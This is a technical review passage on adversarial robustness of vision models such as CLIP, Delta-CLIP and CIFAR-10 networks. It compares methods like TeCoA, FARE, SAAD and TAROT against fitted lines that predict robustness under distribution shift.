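The cheapest way to make CLIP resist attacks is to adversarially train its image encoder for a short time and leave the text encoder alone. Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced a method of this kind called TeCoA. It uses labelled ImageNet images and one prompt for each of the 1,000 classes. If s_k is the cosine between the attacked image and the prompt for class k, and y is the correct class, the loss is

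−log( exp(s_y) / Σ exp(s_k) )

Mao and colleagues reported an average gain in robust accuracy of more than 31 points over ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, argued that this can distort CLIP's treatment of everything outside the 1,000 classes, because the loss depends only on those classes' prompts. Their alternative, FARE, uses no labels or prompts. It trains a new encoder φ so that even the worst permitted perturbation z of an image x gives nearly the same output as the original encoder φ₀ gave for the clean image:

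max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

If the new encoder's output for an image x is within a distance d of the original output φ₀(x), the image's cosine similarity with any prompt changes by at most 2d/‖φ₀(x)‖. A small loss therefore preserves CLIP's answers for any list of classes. Training the new encoder needed only two passes over ImageNet, about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP.

Schlarmann and colleagues compared FARE with a version of TeCoA that they retrained with a stronger attack. With a budget of 4/255 for both training and testing, TeCoA had 44.3% robust accuracy on ImageNet and FARE had 33.3%. On 13 other datasets, FARE averaged 32.4% and TeCoA 31.9%. FARE's small lead comes entirely from PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images on which both models do no better than guessing. Without PCAM, both models average about 31%, so TeCoA's 11-point lead on ImageNet brings no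 overall advantage on the other datasets.

Both methods considerably lower clean accuracy on ImageNet-A. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured 70.8% for the original CLIP, 19.8% for TeCoA and 23.7% for FARE. On ImageNet itself, TeCoA lost less than one point and FARE lost five. They suggest that fine-tuning on ImageNet alone makes the models overfit to it.

The loss also depends on the size of the attack used in training. When the researchers halved it to 2/255, with the same images and number of passes, FARE kept 40.6% accuracy on ImageNet-A and TeCoA kept 32.5%. Adversarial training itself therefore causes some of the loss, as it did for Liu and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L.

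Newer methods have moved partly away from ImageNet labels. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) adversarially fine-tunes CLIP on its original task of matching images with captions, and reports better robustness on other datasets and under domain shifts. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also fine-tunes on web captions. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) still uses ImageNet, and tests on 14 other datasets, mostly with an attack budget of only 1/255.

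Results at such small budgets may not hold at larger ones. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), CLIP models fine-tuned with three earlier methods on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small images, averaged between 2% and 7% robust accuracy on 15 other datasets at a budget of 4/255.

### Adversarial training from the start

Including the attack in pretraining takes more compute. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), a theoretical paper, supports this approach in a simplified setting where a model learns each new task from examples in its input. Adversarial pretraining made the model optimally robust on new tasks without further adversarial training, while ordinary pretraining did not, even with unlimited data. Adversarial pretraining can still reduce clean accuracy.

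Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, adversarially pretrained networks on DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion captioned web images, then adversarially fine-tuned them on ImageNet. Their largest model, with a billion parameters, reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255. This was 11.4 points above the previous best model, and it took about 15 times as much computation as that model. Although the new model trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, it also beat earlier ℓ∞-trained models by about 14 points under an ℓ2 attack and 13 under an ℓ1 attack.

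*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* also reaches this level on ImageNet, reporting 71.54% with synthetic images instead of web images. Neither result covers attacked variants of ImageNet.

Wang, Xie and colleagues did test Delta-CLIP, a model not fine-tuned on ImageNet, on those variants. They trained its image encoder on DataComp-1B, using equal numbers of web and machine-written captions. During training, an attacker perturbs each image to match the wrong captions, and the encoder learns to match it with its own caption. The text encoder, trained beforehand on clean data, stays fixed.

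| Stage | Image size (pixels) | PGD steps | ℓ∞ budget | Images processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

Small images and weak attacks limit the compute needed for the long first stage. Delta-CLIP still processed over 2,000 times as many attacked images, counting repeats, as there would be in two passes over ImageNet.

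The next table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy at 4/255. The TeCoA and FARE models are the versions trained at 4/255. OpenAI's original CLIP has 0% robust accuracy on every set, so its column shows only clean accuracy.

| Test set | Original CLIP | TeCoA | FARE | Delta-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.5% | 74.9% → 42.5% | 70.8% → 35.4% | 74.8% → 60.0% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 69.8% | 64.1% → 30.6% | 62.2% → 23.3% | 66.7% → 49.4% |
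| ImageNet-A | 70.8% | 19.8% → 3.0% | 23.7% → 2.6% | 46.1% → 21.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 87.8% | 74.4% → 41.9% | 80.2% → 40.7% | 91.3% → 81.5% |
| ObjectNet | 68.9% | 39.6% → 13.1% | 43.9% → 9.7% | 63.3% → 42.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.6% | 54.2% → 34.3% | 56.7% → 30.9% | 68.3% → 57.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | 78.4% → 29.7% | 76.3% → 27.2% | 95.1% → 68.0% |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 77.9% | 37.8% → 8.5% | 63.8% → 12.7% | 91.7% → 88.0% |
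| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 62.6% | 22.5% → 6.5% | 18.2% → 11.1% | 37.8% → 5.0% |

Delta-CLIP is far more robust than the fine-tuned models on every set except EuroSAT, and its clean accuracy is close to the original CLIP's on most sets. Its clean accuracy is lower on ImageNet-A, but adversarial training may not be the cause, because an ordinary CLIP model trained on a different public web collection scores 46.5% there, almost the same as Delta-CLIP.

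The extremes fit the idea that robustness depends on what the training images cover. The web has many captioned photographs of cars, and the attack lowers Delta-CLIP's accuracy on Stanford Cars by less than four points. Delta-CLIP has almost no robustness on satellite images labelled by land use, which are presumably much rarer on the web. This explanation is only a guess from two datasets, and nobody has counted the relevant images in DataComp-1B.

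The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial pretraining, because Delta-CLIP is also a larger network than the other two, takes larger images, was trained on different data and was trained against a stronger attack in its last stage. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) may provide a useful control, since it applied FARE to a CLIP network of Delta-CLIP's size, though with a budget of 2/255. The robust accuracies come from 1,000 random images per dataset, so each has a margin of error of up to three points.

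### Better conversion or a higher starting point?

If adversarial pretraining only moved models along the robust line, Delta-CLIP's results on the variants would be predictable from its 60.0% on ImageNet. OODRobustBench's line for natural shifts uses the same four sets (ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet), so it offers a rough check of this. On that line, robust accuracy under shift is 0.43 times ImageNet robust accuracy, minus 4.79.

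| Model | Robust accuracy, ImageNet | Average over the four variants | Predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 42.5% | 22.2% | 13.5% |
| FARE | 35.4% | 19.1% | 10.4% |
| Delta-CLIP | 60.0% | 48.9% | 21.0% |

Delta-CLIP is about 28 points above the line, whereas the techniques that Li and colleagues compared in OODRobustBench moved models by no more than two points. Higher robust accuracy on ImageNet can't explain this difference, because the large Swin transformer in their study has almost the same accuracy, 59.8%. From TeCoA to Delta-CLIP in the table, each extra point on ImageNet also comes with 1.5 extra points on the variants, over three times the slope of the line.

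Differences in testing could account for a few of the 28 points. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 17.9% on ObjectNet in Liu and colleagues' benchmark but 35.8% in Wang, Jia and colleagues' benchmark, although its ImageNet accuracy is about 76% in both. One reason may be that the benchmarks let the model choose from different lists of labels. An 18-point difference on one of four test sets would change their average by 4.5 points. That could explain much of TeCoA's and FARE's lead over the line, but only a small part of Delta-CLIP's.

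The rule of constant probit cost from the earlier discussion of margins helps to find the source of the gain. It assumes that an attack lowers accuracy by as many probit units on shifted images as on ImageNet. For Delta-CLIP that cost is 0.415 units, and for TeCoA it is 0.860. Combining each model's clean accuracies on the four variants with each cost gives these predicted averages:

| | TeCoA's attack cost | Delta-CLIP's attack cost |
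|---|---|---|
| TeCoA's clean accuracies | 23% | 36% |
| Delta-CLIP's clean accuracies | 37% | 53% |

The two real models, on the diagonal, have measured averages of 22% and 49%, so the rule works reasonably well. About half of Delta-CLIP's advantage over TeCoA comes from classifying more of the shifted images correctly before any attack, and the other half from losing less accuracy to the attack, on ImageNet as well as on the variants. The calculation provides no evidence that Delta-CLIP's resistance to attack survives a shift unusually well. If anything, the model does slightly worse on the variants than its accuracy loss on ImageNet predicts, mainly because of ImageNet-A.

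So Delta-CLIP does convert robust accuracy on ImageNet into robust accuracy on the variants at a much better rate than ImageNet models do. Whether it converts in-distribution (ID) robustness into OOD robustness any better is a different question, because ImageNet isn't its training distribution. Its robust accuracy is higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, which would be very odd if ImageNet-R were the unfamiliar set. (Having only 200 classes also makes ImageNet-R easier.)

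Fitting a new line properly would require robust accuracy on held-out DataComp-1B images as the ID score, and test sets checked for overlap with the training data. It would also require many adversarially pretrained models of different sizes and training lengths, all tested with the same attack. Delta-CLIP is a single model, which isn't enough to determine a new line even if it lies above the old one.

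### What later fine-tuning does

Users often fine-tune a pretrained model for their own task without training on attacks. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, tracked both kinds of robustness during this step. They started from a vision transformer with ordinary pretraining on ImageNet-21K and produced 231 models with seven fine-tuning methods. They measured adversarial robustness on five datasets, using a 15-step PGD attack with a budget of 1/255. To measure robustness to dataset shift, they fine-tuned on one style of image, such as clip art, and tested on other styles without an attack.

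Robust accuracy rose with clean accuracy at first, then fell. On Caltech256, a set of everyday objects, it reached about 25% after 400 training steps with several of the methods and then dropped to about 10%. Clean accuracy had reached about 90% by step 1,000. Clean accuracy on unfamiliar styles rose with ordinary test accuracy and then levelled off. Stopping training at the best clean accuracy would therefore keep most of the robustness to unfamiliar styles but lose over half of the peak robustness to attack.

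The fine-tuning method also mattered. BitFit, which changes only the constants each layer adds to its output, gave the best balance between clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On three harder datasets, the best balance came from Compacter, which inserts small trainable modules around the attention layers. Updating every weight gave a worse balance but the highest accuracy on unfamiliar styles, about 73%, while retraining only the final layer gave the lowest, about 61%.

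These experiments didn't include adversarially pretrained models or attacks on the shifted images. They can't show whether ordinary fine-tuning would erase the robustness of a model like Delta-CLIP, or whether that robustness would decline faster on shifted images than on familiar ones.

### More data or larger models?

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the images are altered, fell by 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size.

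These two effects overlap because the larger models tended to have more training data (correlation 0.59). When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, the effect of model size stayed at 12.5 points per tenfold increase, but the effect of data shrank to 0.46. Across the range of dataset sizes, the separate fit implies a drop of 13.5 points from more data, while the joint fit implies a drop of only 2. The model with the lowest success rate, 10.3%, was a large DINOv2 network trained on 142 million carefully selected images. The researchers conclude that data quality, architecture and training objective matter more than scale alone.

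The paper's "attacks" are random colour changes, geometric patterns laid over the image, inserted objects, the ImageNet-C corruptions and the restyled pictures of ImageNet-R. Despite the paper's title, none of these is an optimised perturbation within an ℓp budget. They don't use the model's gradients and have no size limit, so the results concern what this report calls dataset shift. One of the 36 models is OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, the same design that had 0% accuracy under optimised attacks at 4/255 in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests.

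## Can a training method lift a model above the line?

Larger networks, newer architectures and extra images of the same sort mostly move models along the robust line, with a point or two of lift at best. A different training method might do more. Li and colleagues measure the lift by adversarial effective robustness. For CIFAR-10 models under the usual ℓ∞ attack, this is

adversarial effective robustness = OOD robust accuracy − (0.715 × ID robust accuracy − 5.23)

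The part in brackets is the fitted line, with equal weight on natural shifts and corruptions.

### What a positive value is worth

One method, variation regularisation, penalises a network when two perturbed copies of the same image produce very different outputs. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way has 49.9% ID robust accuracy, so the line predicts 0.715 × 49.9 − 5.23 = 30.4% on shifted images. The network scores 31.8%, about 1.4 points above the line. (The published figure is +1.5, since the coefficients here are rounded.)

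The comparison network, trained with ordinary PGD adversarial training, has 52.4% ID robust accuracy and 31.6% OOD, which puts it 0.6 points below the line. Variation regularisation is 2.1 points better relative to the line, but its OOD robust accuracy is only 0.3 points higher. The other 1.8 points come from its lower ID robust accuracy, which lowers the OOD robust accuracy that the line predicts.

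A model can be further above the line than another and still do worse on shifted images, as with ViT-B and Swin-B on ImageNet. One CIFAR-10 ViT-B has 46.6% ID robust accuracy and 29.6% OOD robust accuracy, which puts it 1.5 points above the line. Another, trained with different data augmentation, has 51.6% and 32.1% but is only 0.5 points above the line.

The measure is only informative for models with roughly 20% to 70% ID robust accuracy, the range where Li and colleagues fitted the line. Below that range, a model can score well despite very low robust accuracy. One network, adversarially trained against the recolouring attack ReColor, scores +2.6 with an OOD robust accuracy of only 3.4%. A program that answers "frog" to every picture would score about +8. No perturbation can change its answer, so its robust accuracy is about 10% on both familiar and shifted images, while the line predicts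 1.9% on the shifted ones.

### Methods built for shifted images alone

CARD-Deck and RLAT are designed for high accuracy on corrupted images when there is no attacker. CARD-Deck, which combines several compressed networks, is the model mentioned earlier with 83.5% clean accuracy but only 0.5% robust accuracy on shifted CIFAR-10 images. RLAT, a form of adversarial training designed for corruptions, has 80.4% clean accuracy and 0.06% robust accuracy on these images.

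These two models had almost no robustness to lose in the shift (1.0% and 0.2% on familiar images). The formula still gives both of them about +5, because the line predicts a negative accuracy for any model with so little ID robustness. Their results do show that training for corruptions, even when very successful, does not protect against an attacker who searches for the worst perturbation.

### An attempt to combine the two aims

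MSD+REx joins a method from each field. MSD is adversarial training against several norms at once. At each step, the attacker works out the best move under each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. REx, short for risk extrapolation, comes from research on distribution shift. It divides the training data into domains and minimises

sum of the domains' losses + β × variance of the domains' losses

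where β is a weight that the user chooses. The hope is that a model with similar losses in every training domain will also cope with a new one.

*Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues, 2022) treated different attacks and the unattacked images as the domains. REx improved worst-case accuracy over sets of attacks, including attacks absent from training, even when it was added to MSD. But it often lowered accuracy on the easiest domains, such as unattacked images.

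Li and colleagues tested MSD+REx on shifted images and measured 26.2% robust accuracy, compared with 30.2% for standard adversarial training. The line predicts a gap of this size between any two models whose ID robust accuracies differ by 5.6 points, so the lower score alone doesn't show that robustness transfers worse with MSD+REx.

The test is also weak evidence about combining the two fields in general. REx evened out the losses between attacks, but all the training images came from CIFAR-10, so the training did not reward the network for being equally robust on photographs and drawings. A more direct test would attack images from several sources during training and penalise differences in loss between the sources. Li and colleagues still consider combining adversarial training with methods for distribution shift a promising direction.

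### Four changes to adversarial training

Li and colleagues found much larger lifts with variation regularisation and three other methods:

- Hypersphere embedding rescales the network's internal features and its class weights to a fixed length. The score for each class then depends only on the angle between the two.
- MMA (max-margin adversarial training) gives each image its own perturbation budget. It estimates how far a correctly classified image is from the decision boundary and trains at that distance, to push the boundary further away.
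- Adaptive smoothing blends the outputs of an accurate ordinary network and a robust one. A third network decides the proportions for each image.

The table lists each method under the baseline that Li and colleagues chose for it. "New images" means the usual attack on shifted images. "New attacks" means the average over six unfamiliar attacks on familiar images, which has its own fitted line.

| Network | ID robust accuracy | Robust accuracy, new images | Lift, new images | Robust accuracy, new attacks | Lift, new attacks |
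|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52.4% | 31.6% | −0.6 | 26.5% | −2.8 |
| Variation regularisation | 49.9% | 31.8% | +1.5 | 34.7% | +6.6 |
| Baseline | 53.5% | 32.1% | −0.9 | 27.9% | −1.9 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 53.8% | 32.5% | −0.7 | 46.2% | +16.2 |
| Baseline | 39.0% | 22.2% | −0.4 | 21.8% | −1.3 |
| MMA | 41.9% | 24.7% | 0.0 | 35.1% | +10.7 |
| Baseline | 66.0% | 42.6% | +0.7 | 34.0% | −1.7 |
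| Adaptive smoothing | 69.5% | 43.3% | −1.0 | 46.7% | +9.4 |

All the large lifts are against new attacks. On new images, hypersphere embedding does almost exactly as well as its baseline. MMA gains 2.5 points there, but 2.1 of those are expected from its higher ID robustness. MMA's baseline is also weak, since other PGD-trained networks reach 53% ID robust accuracy.

Adaptive smoothing seems to do slightly worse on new images than its ID robustness predicts. Its ID robust accuracy is 3.5 points above its baseline's, which should add about 2.5 points on shifted images, but it gains only 0.7. The WideResNet-70-16 of Wang and colleagues is closer to it in ID robust accuracy, at 70.7%. That model scores 44.4% on new images, about a point more than adaptive smoothing, and 35.8% against new attacks, about 11 points less. Adaptive smoothing may do worse on new images because its blending network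 must recognise attacks on images unlike its training data, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

Only variation regularisation is clearly above the line for shifted images, and its clean accuracy is much lower than the baseline's. Without an attack, it correctly classifies 72.7% of in-distribution (ID) images, compared with the baseline's 86.5%, and 56.1% of shifted (OOD) images, compared with 68.1%. This 12-point drop in OOD clean accuracy comes with a gain of only 0.3 points in OOD robust accuracy. A lift of 1.5 points would also raise the predicted limit for a model with perfect ID robustness only slightly, from about 66% to 68%.

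These results make the benchmark's overall ranking easy to misread. The overall score averages robustness to new images and to new attacks, so hypersphere embedding rises from 70th place on ID robustness to third overall, and adaptive smoothing comes first. Several lower-ranked models would be better choices for someone who expects the usual attack on unfamiliar images.

It makes some sense that a method can produce one kind of gain without the other. All four methods change how a network responds to perturbations of CIFAR-10 images, which may well help against other types of perturbation, but none of them trains the network on images in other styles, such as a cartoon frog.

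### Would the gains survive stronger attacks?

The gains against unfamiliar attacks are large enough to be suspicious, because weak attacks have often made a defence look more robust than it is. Li and colleagues checked their main attack, MM5, against AutoAttack, but did not check whether the gains shrink under stronger versions of the six unfamiliar attacks, or under adaptive versions, which are designed for a particular defence. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so the scores against unfamiliar attacks are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and it is unknown how close they are to the true values.

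Hypersphere embedding shows the largest gain above the line. For a model with 53.8% ID robust accuracy, the fitted lines predict averages of 48.6% on the two unfamiliar attacks that use standard norms and 20.6% on the other four. If the network only matches the prediction for the first two, it must average about 45% on the other four, more than twice the predicted value, to reach its overall average of 46.2%.

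That could be real robustness, or the attacks could be failing for technical reasons. LPA, for example, tries to maximize the network's loss minus a penalty for visible changes to the image. Hypersphere embedding fixes the scale of the scores that go into that loss. This could upset the balance between the loss and the penalty and make the attack weaker than on other networks, though this is only a conjecture. A simple check would be to craft attacked images on the baseline network and test them on the hypersphere network. If they fooled it more often than direct attacks do, the direct attacks would be too weak.

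MMA also warrants mild caution. MM5 overestimated robust accuracy on two models, one of them an MMA network, and Li and colleagues had to use a heavier attack on them. This correction applied only to the familiar attack. A purpose-built attack would be worth trying on adaptive smoothing too, because an attacker has to get useful gradients through three networks at once.

The results on new images are more reliable because they use the attack that Li and colleagues did check. In any case, a stronger attack could only lower the methods' robust accuracy, and it would have to lower the baselines' robust accuracy by more to reveal a hidden advantage.

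### Data augmentation

Data augmentation randomly alters the training images to give the network more variety. The simplest version crops each image slightly differently every time. TrivialAugment also applies one randomly chosen operation, such as a rotation or a colour change, at a random strength. Li and colleagues compared these two methods with two more elaborate ones, AutoAugment and IDBH, on two architectures.

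| Augmentation | ViT-B: ID → OOD robust accuracy | ViT-B: lift | WideResNet-34-10: ID → OOD robust accuracy | WideResNet-34-10: lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 47.0% → 28.9% | +0.5 | 52.4% → 31.6% | −0.6 |
| TrivialAugment | 46.6% → 29.6% | +1.5 | 54.2% → 32.9% | −0.5 |
| AutoAugment | 48.1% → 29.8% | +0.7 | 55.1% → 32.2% | −1.9 |
| IDBH | 51.6% → 32.1% | +0.5 | 55.6% → 33.0% | −1.4 |

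TrivialAugment has the highest adversarial effective robustness on both architectures. On ViT-B, it raises robustness on shifted images by 0.7 points while slightly lowering ID robustness, so the whole gain is beyond what the line predicts. But on the WideResNet, it raises robustness on shifted images by 1.4 points, and the line predicts 1.3 of those points from the improvement in ID robustness.

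AutoAugment's effect also depends on the architecture. It barely changes ViT-B's position relative to the line but lowers the WideResNet's. On the WideResNet, it raises ID robustness by 2.7 points, which should add 1.9 points on shifted images according to the line, but the actual gain is only 0.6. This is consistent with the unusual losses under noise that Li and colleagues observed in models trained with AutoAugment and IDBH. IDBH still has the highest OOD robust accuracy on both architectures because it raises ID robustness most.

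Each row describes one trained network per architecture, so differences of a few tenths of a point could easily come from variation between training runs. As with the four training methods, augmentation helps more against new attacks. Against those attacks, TrivialAugment's lift exceeds random cropping's by 3.2 points on ViT-B and 1.3 points on the WideResNet.

The first version of Li and colleagues' paper, from 2023, presented extra data, augmentation, newer architectures and particular forms of regularisation as ways to improve OOD robustness. The published version concludes that most techniques bring "relatively limited or even no adversarial effective robustness" and are unlikely to change the linear trend much. Both can be true because a technique can raise OOD robust accuracy by moving a model along the line. The published conclusion is the better guide to whether the line can change.

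The published version makes an exception for some adversarial training methods, which it says could raise OOD performance above the predicted limits. This claim is reasonable for new attacks if the gains hold up under better testing. For new images, its only support is a 1.5-point gain from variation regularisation.

### SAAD: learning from a robust teacher

Later papers have reported better results on shifted images too. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) studied how a small network, the student, can learn robustness by imitating a large robust one, the teacher. They found that a more robust teacher can produce a less robust student. With one standard method, Bartoldson and colleagues' teacher, at 73.7% robust accuracy, produced a student with 44.1%, while a teacher with 56.9% produced one with 52.2%.

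Lee and Chung trace the problem to attacks that fool the student but barely change the teacher's output. The teacher's outputs on those images are very confident, and a student trained to match them tends to overfit to the attacked training images. Lee and Chung's method, SAAD, weights each training image by the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked version. Entropy is high when the teacher spreads its probability over several classes and close to zero when it puts nearly all of it on one. The student therefore learns mainly from images on which the attack also makes the teacher less confident.

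SAAD was tested on OODRobustBench with a ResNet-18 student. The table compares it with ARD, an early distillation method, and IGDM, the strongest earlier method in the test. The last two columns give the values the fitted lines predict from each student's ID robust accuracy.

| Method | ID robust accuracy | OOD robust accuracy | Predicted, corruptions only | Predicted, equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
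| ARD | 40.8% | 25.9% | 28.1% | 23.9% |
| IGDM | 44.8% | 30.4% | 31.2% | 26.8% |
| SAAD | 50.4% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 30.8% |

Whether SAAD is above the line depends on which shifts the OOD average covers, and Lee and Chung don't state this clearly. Their description mentions corruptions such as noise and blur, and the clean accuracies also suggest that the average covers only corruptions. The SAAD student has 83.7% clean accuracy on familiar images and 74.5% on shifted ones. In Li and colleagues' table, where natural shifts count for half, models with 83% to 85% on familiar images have only 65% to 67% on shifted ones. If the average covers only corruptions, SAAD is 0.3 points below the line. If corruptions and natural shifts are weighted equally, SAAD is 4.6 points above the line, but IGDM is also above it, by 3.6 points.

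Either way, higher ID robustness explains most of SAAD's advantage over IGDM. SAAD gains 5.6 points on ID images and 5.0 on shifted ones, and the two lines predict 4.4 and 4.0 of those 5.0 points. Against new attacks it gains 2.4 points, slightly less than its ID robustness predicts. SAAD is useful for making small networks more robust, especially for someone who can't choose the teacher. Much of the benefit disappears with a more suitable teacher, with which IGDM reaches 52.6% ID robust accuracy and SAAD 52.7%.

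### TAROT: training on the shifted images

A more direct approach is to let the network see the shifted images during training. In addition to proving a bound on robust error, Yang and colleagues used TAROT to train networks with labelled images from a source domain and unlabelled images from a target domain. The method has three parts:

1. A teacher with no defence against attack, already adapted to the target domain, guesses labels for the target images.
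2. The main network starts from robustly pretrained features and learns to give those labels even when the target images are under attack.
3. An extra output layer searches for differences between the network's behaviour on attacked target images and on clean source images, and the network adjusts its features to remove them.

The strongest competitor, pseudo-labelling, uses the first two parts without the third. All the robust accuracies below are on the target domain, under AutoAttack.

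| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Pseudo-labelling | TAROT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 (office objects) | 16/255 | 83.0% | 83.3% |
| OfficeHome (four styles of picture) | 16/255 | 44.4% | 46.8% |
| VisDA2017 (synthetic to real images) | 8/255 | 37.8% | 37.8% |
| DomainNet (average over 20 pairs of styles) | 4/255 | 19.6% | 22.2% |

The third part adds two or three points on OfficeHome and DomainNet and almost nothing on the other two datasets. The first two parts matter far more. RFA tries to preserve robust pretrained features but doesn't attack the target images in training, and it averages only 8.5% on OfficeHome.

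Yang and colleagues didn't fit a line across models, so we can't calculate TAROT's adversarial effective robustness. It is also unclear what would count as in-distribution data, because once a network has trained on attacked images from the target domain, those images are no longer out-of-distribution in the usual sense, even if it never saw their true labels.

A fairer test of generalisation uses domains the network never saw. On OfficeHome, Yang and colleagues trained with photographs as the target and one other style as the source, then attacked the networks on the two remaining styles with a budget of 8/255. Over the six combinations, robust accuracy averages 28.2% for pseudo-labelling and 29.8% for TAROT. The difference ranges from a gain of 3.8 points for TAROT to a loss of about one point.

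TAROT's robust accuracy averages 77.0% on the source domains, compared with 32.9% for pseudo-labelling. This 44-point lead probably overstates the improvement, because TAROT classifies 94% to 98% of the unattacked source images correctly, which suggests that the test reused training images. If source robustness is still used as the ID score, hardly any of the improvement carries over to unseen styles. If the photographs are used as ID data instead, TAROT's lead on them is about two points at the larger budget of 16/255, and a 1.6-point gain on unseen styles is roughly what movement along a line would produce.

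TAROT is therefore most useful when the user already has images from the new setting, as a hospital with a new scanner might. Users who can't collect such images in advance get only the much smaller gain on unseen domains.
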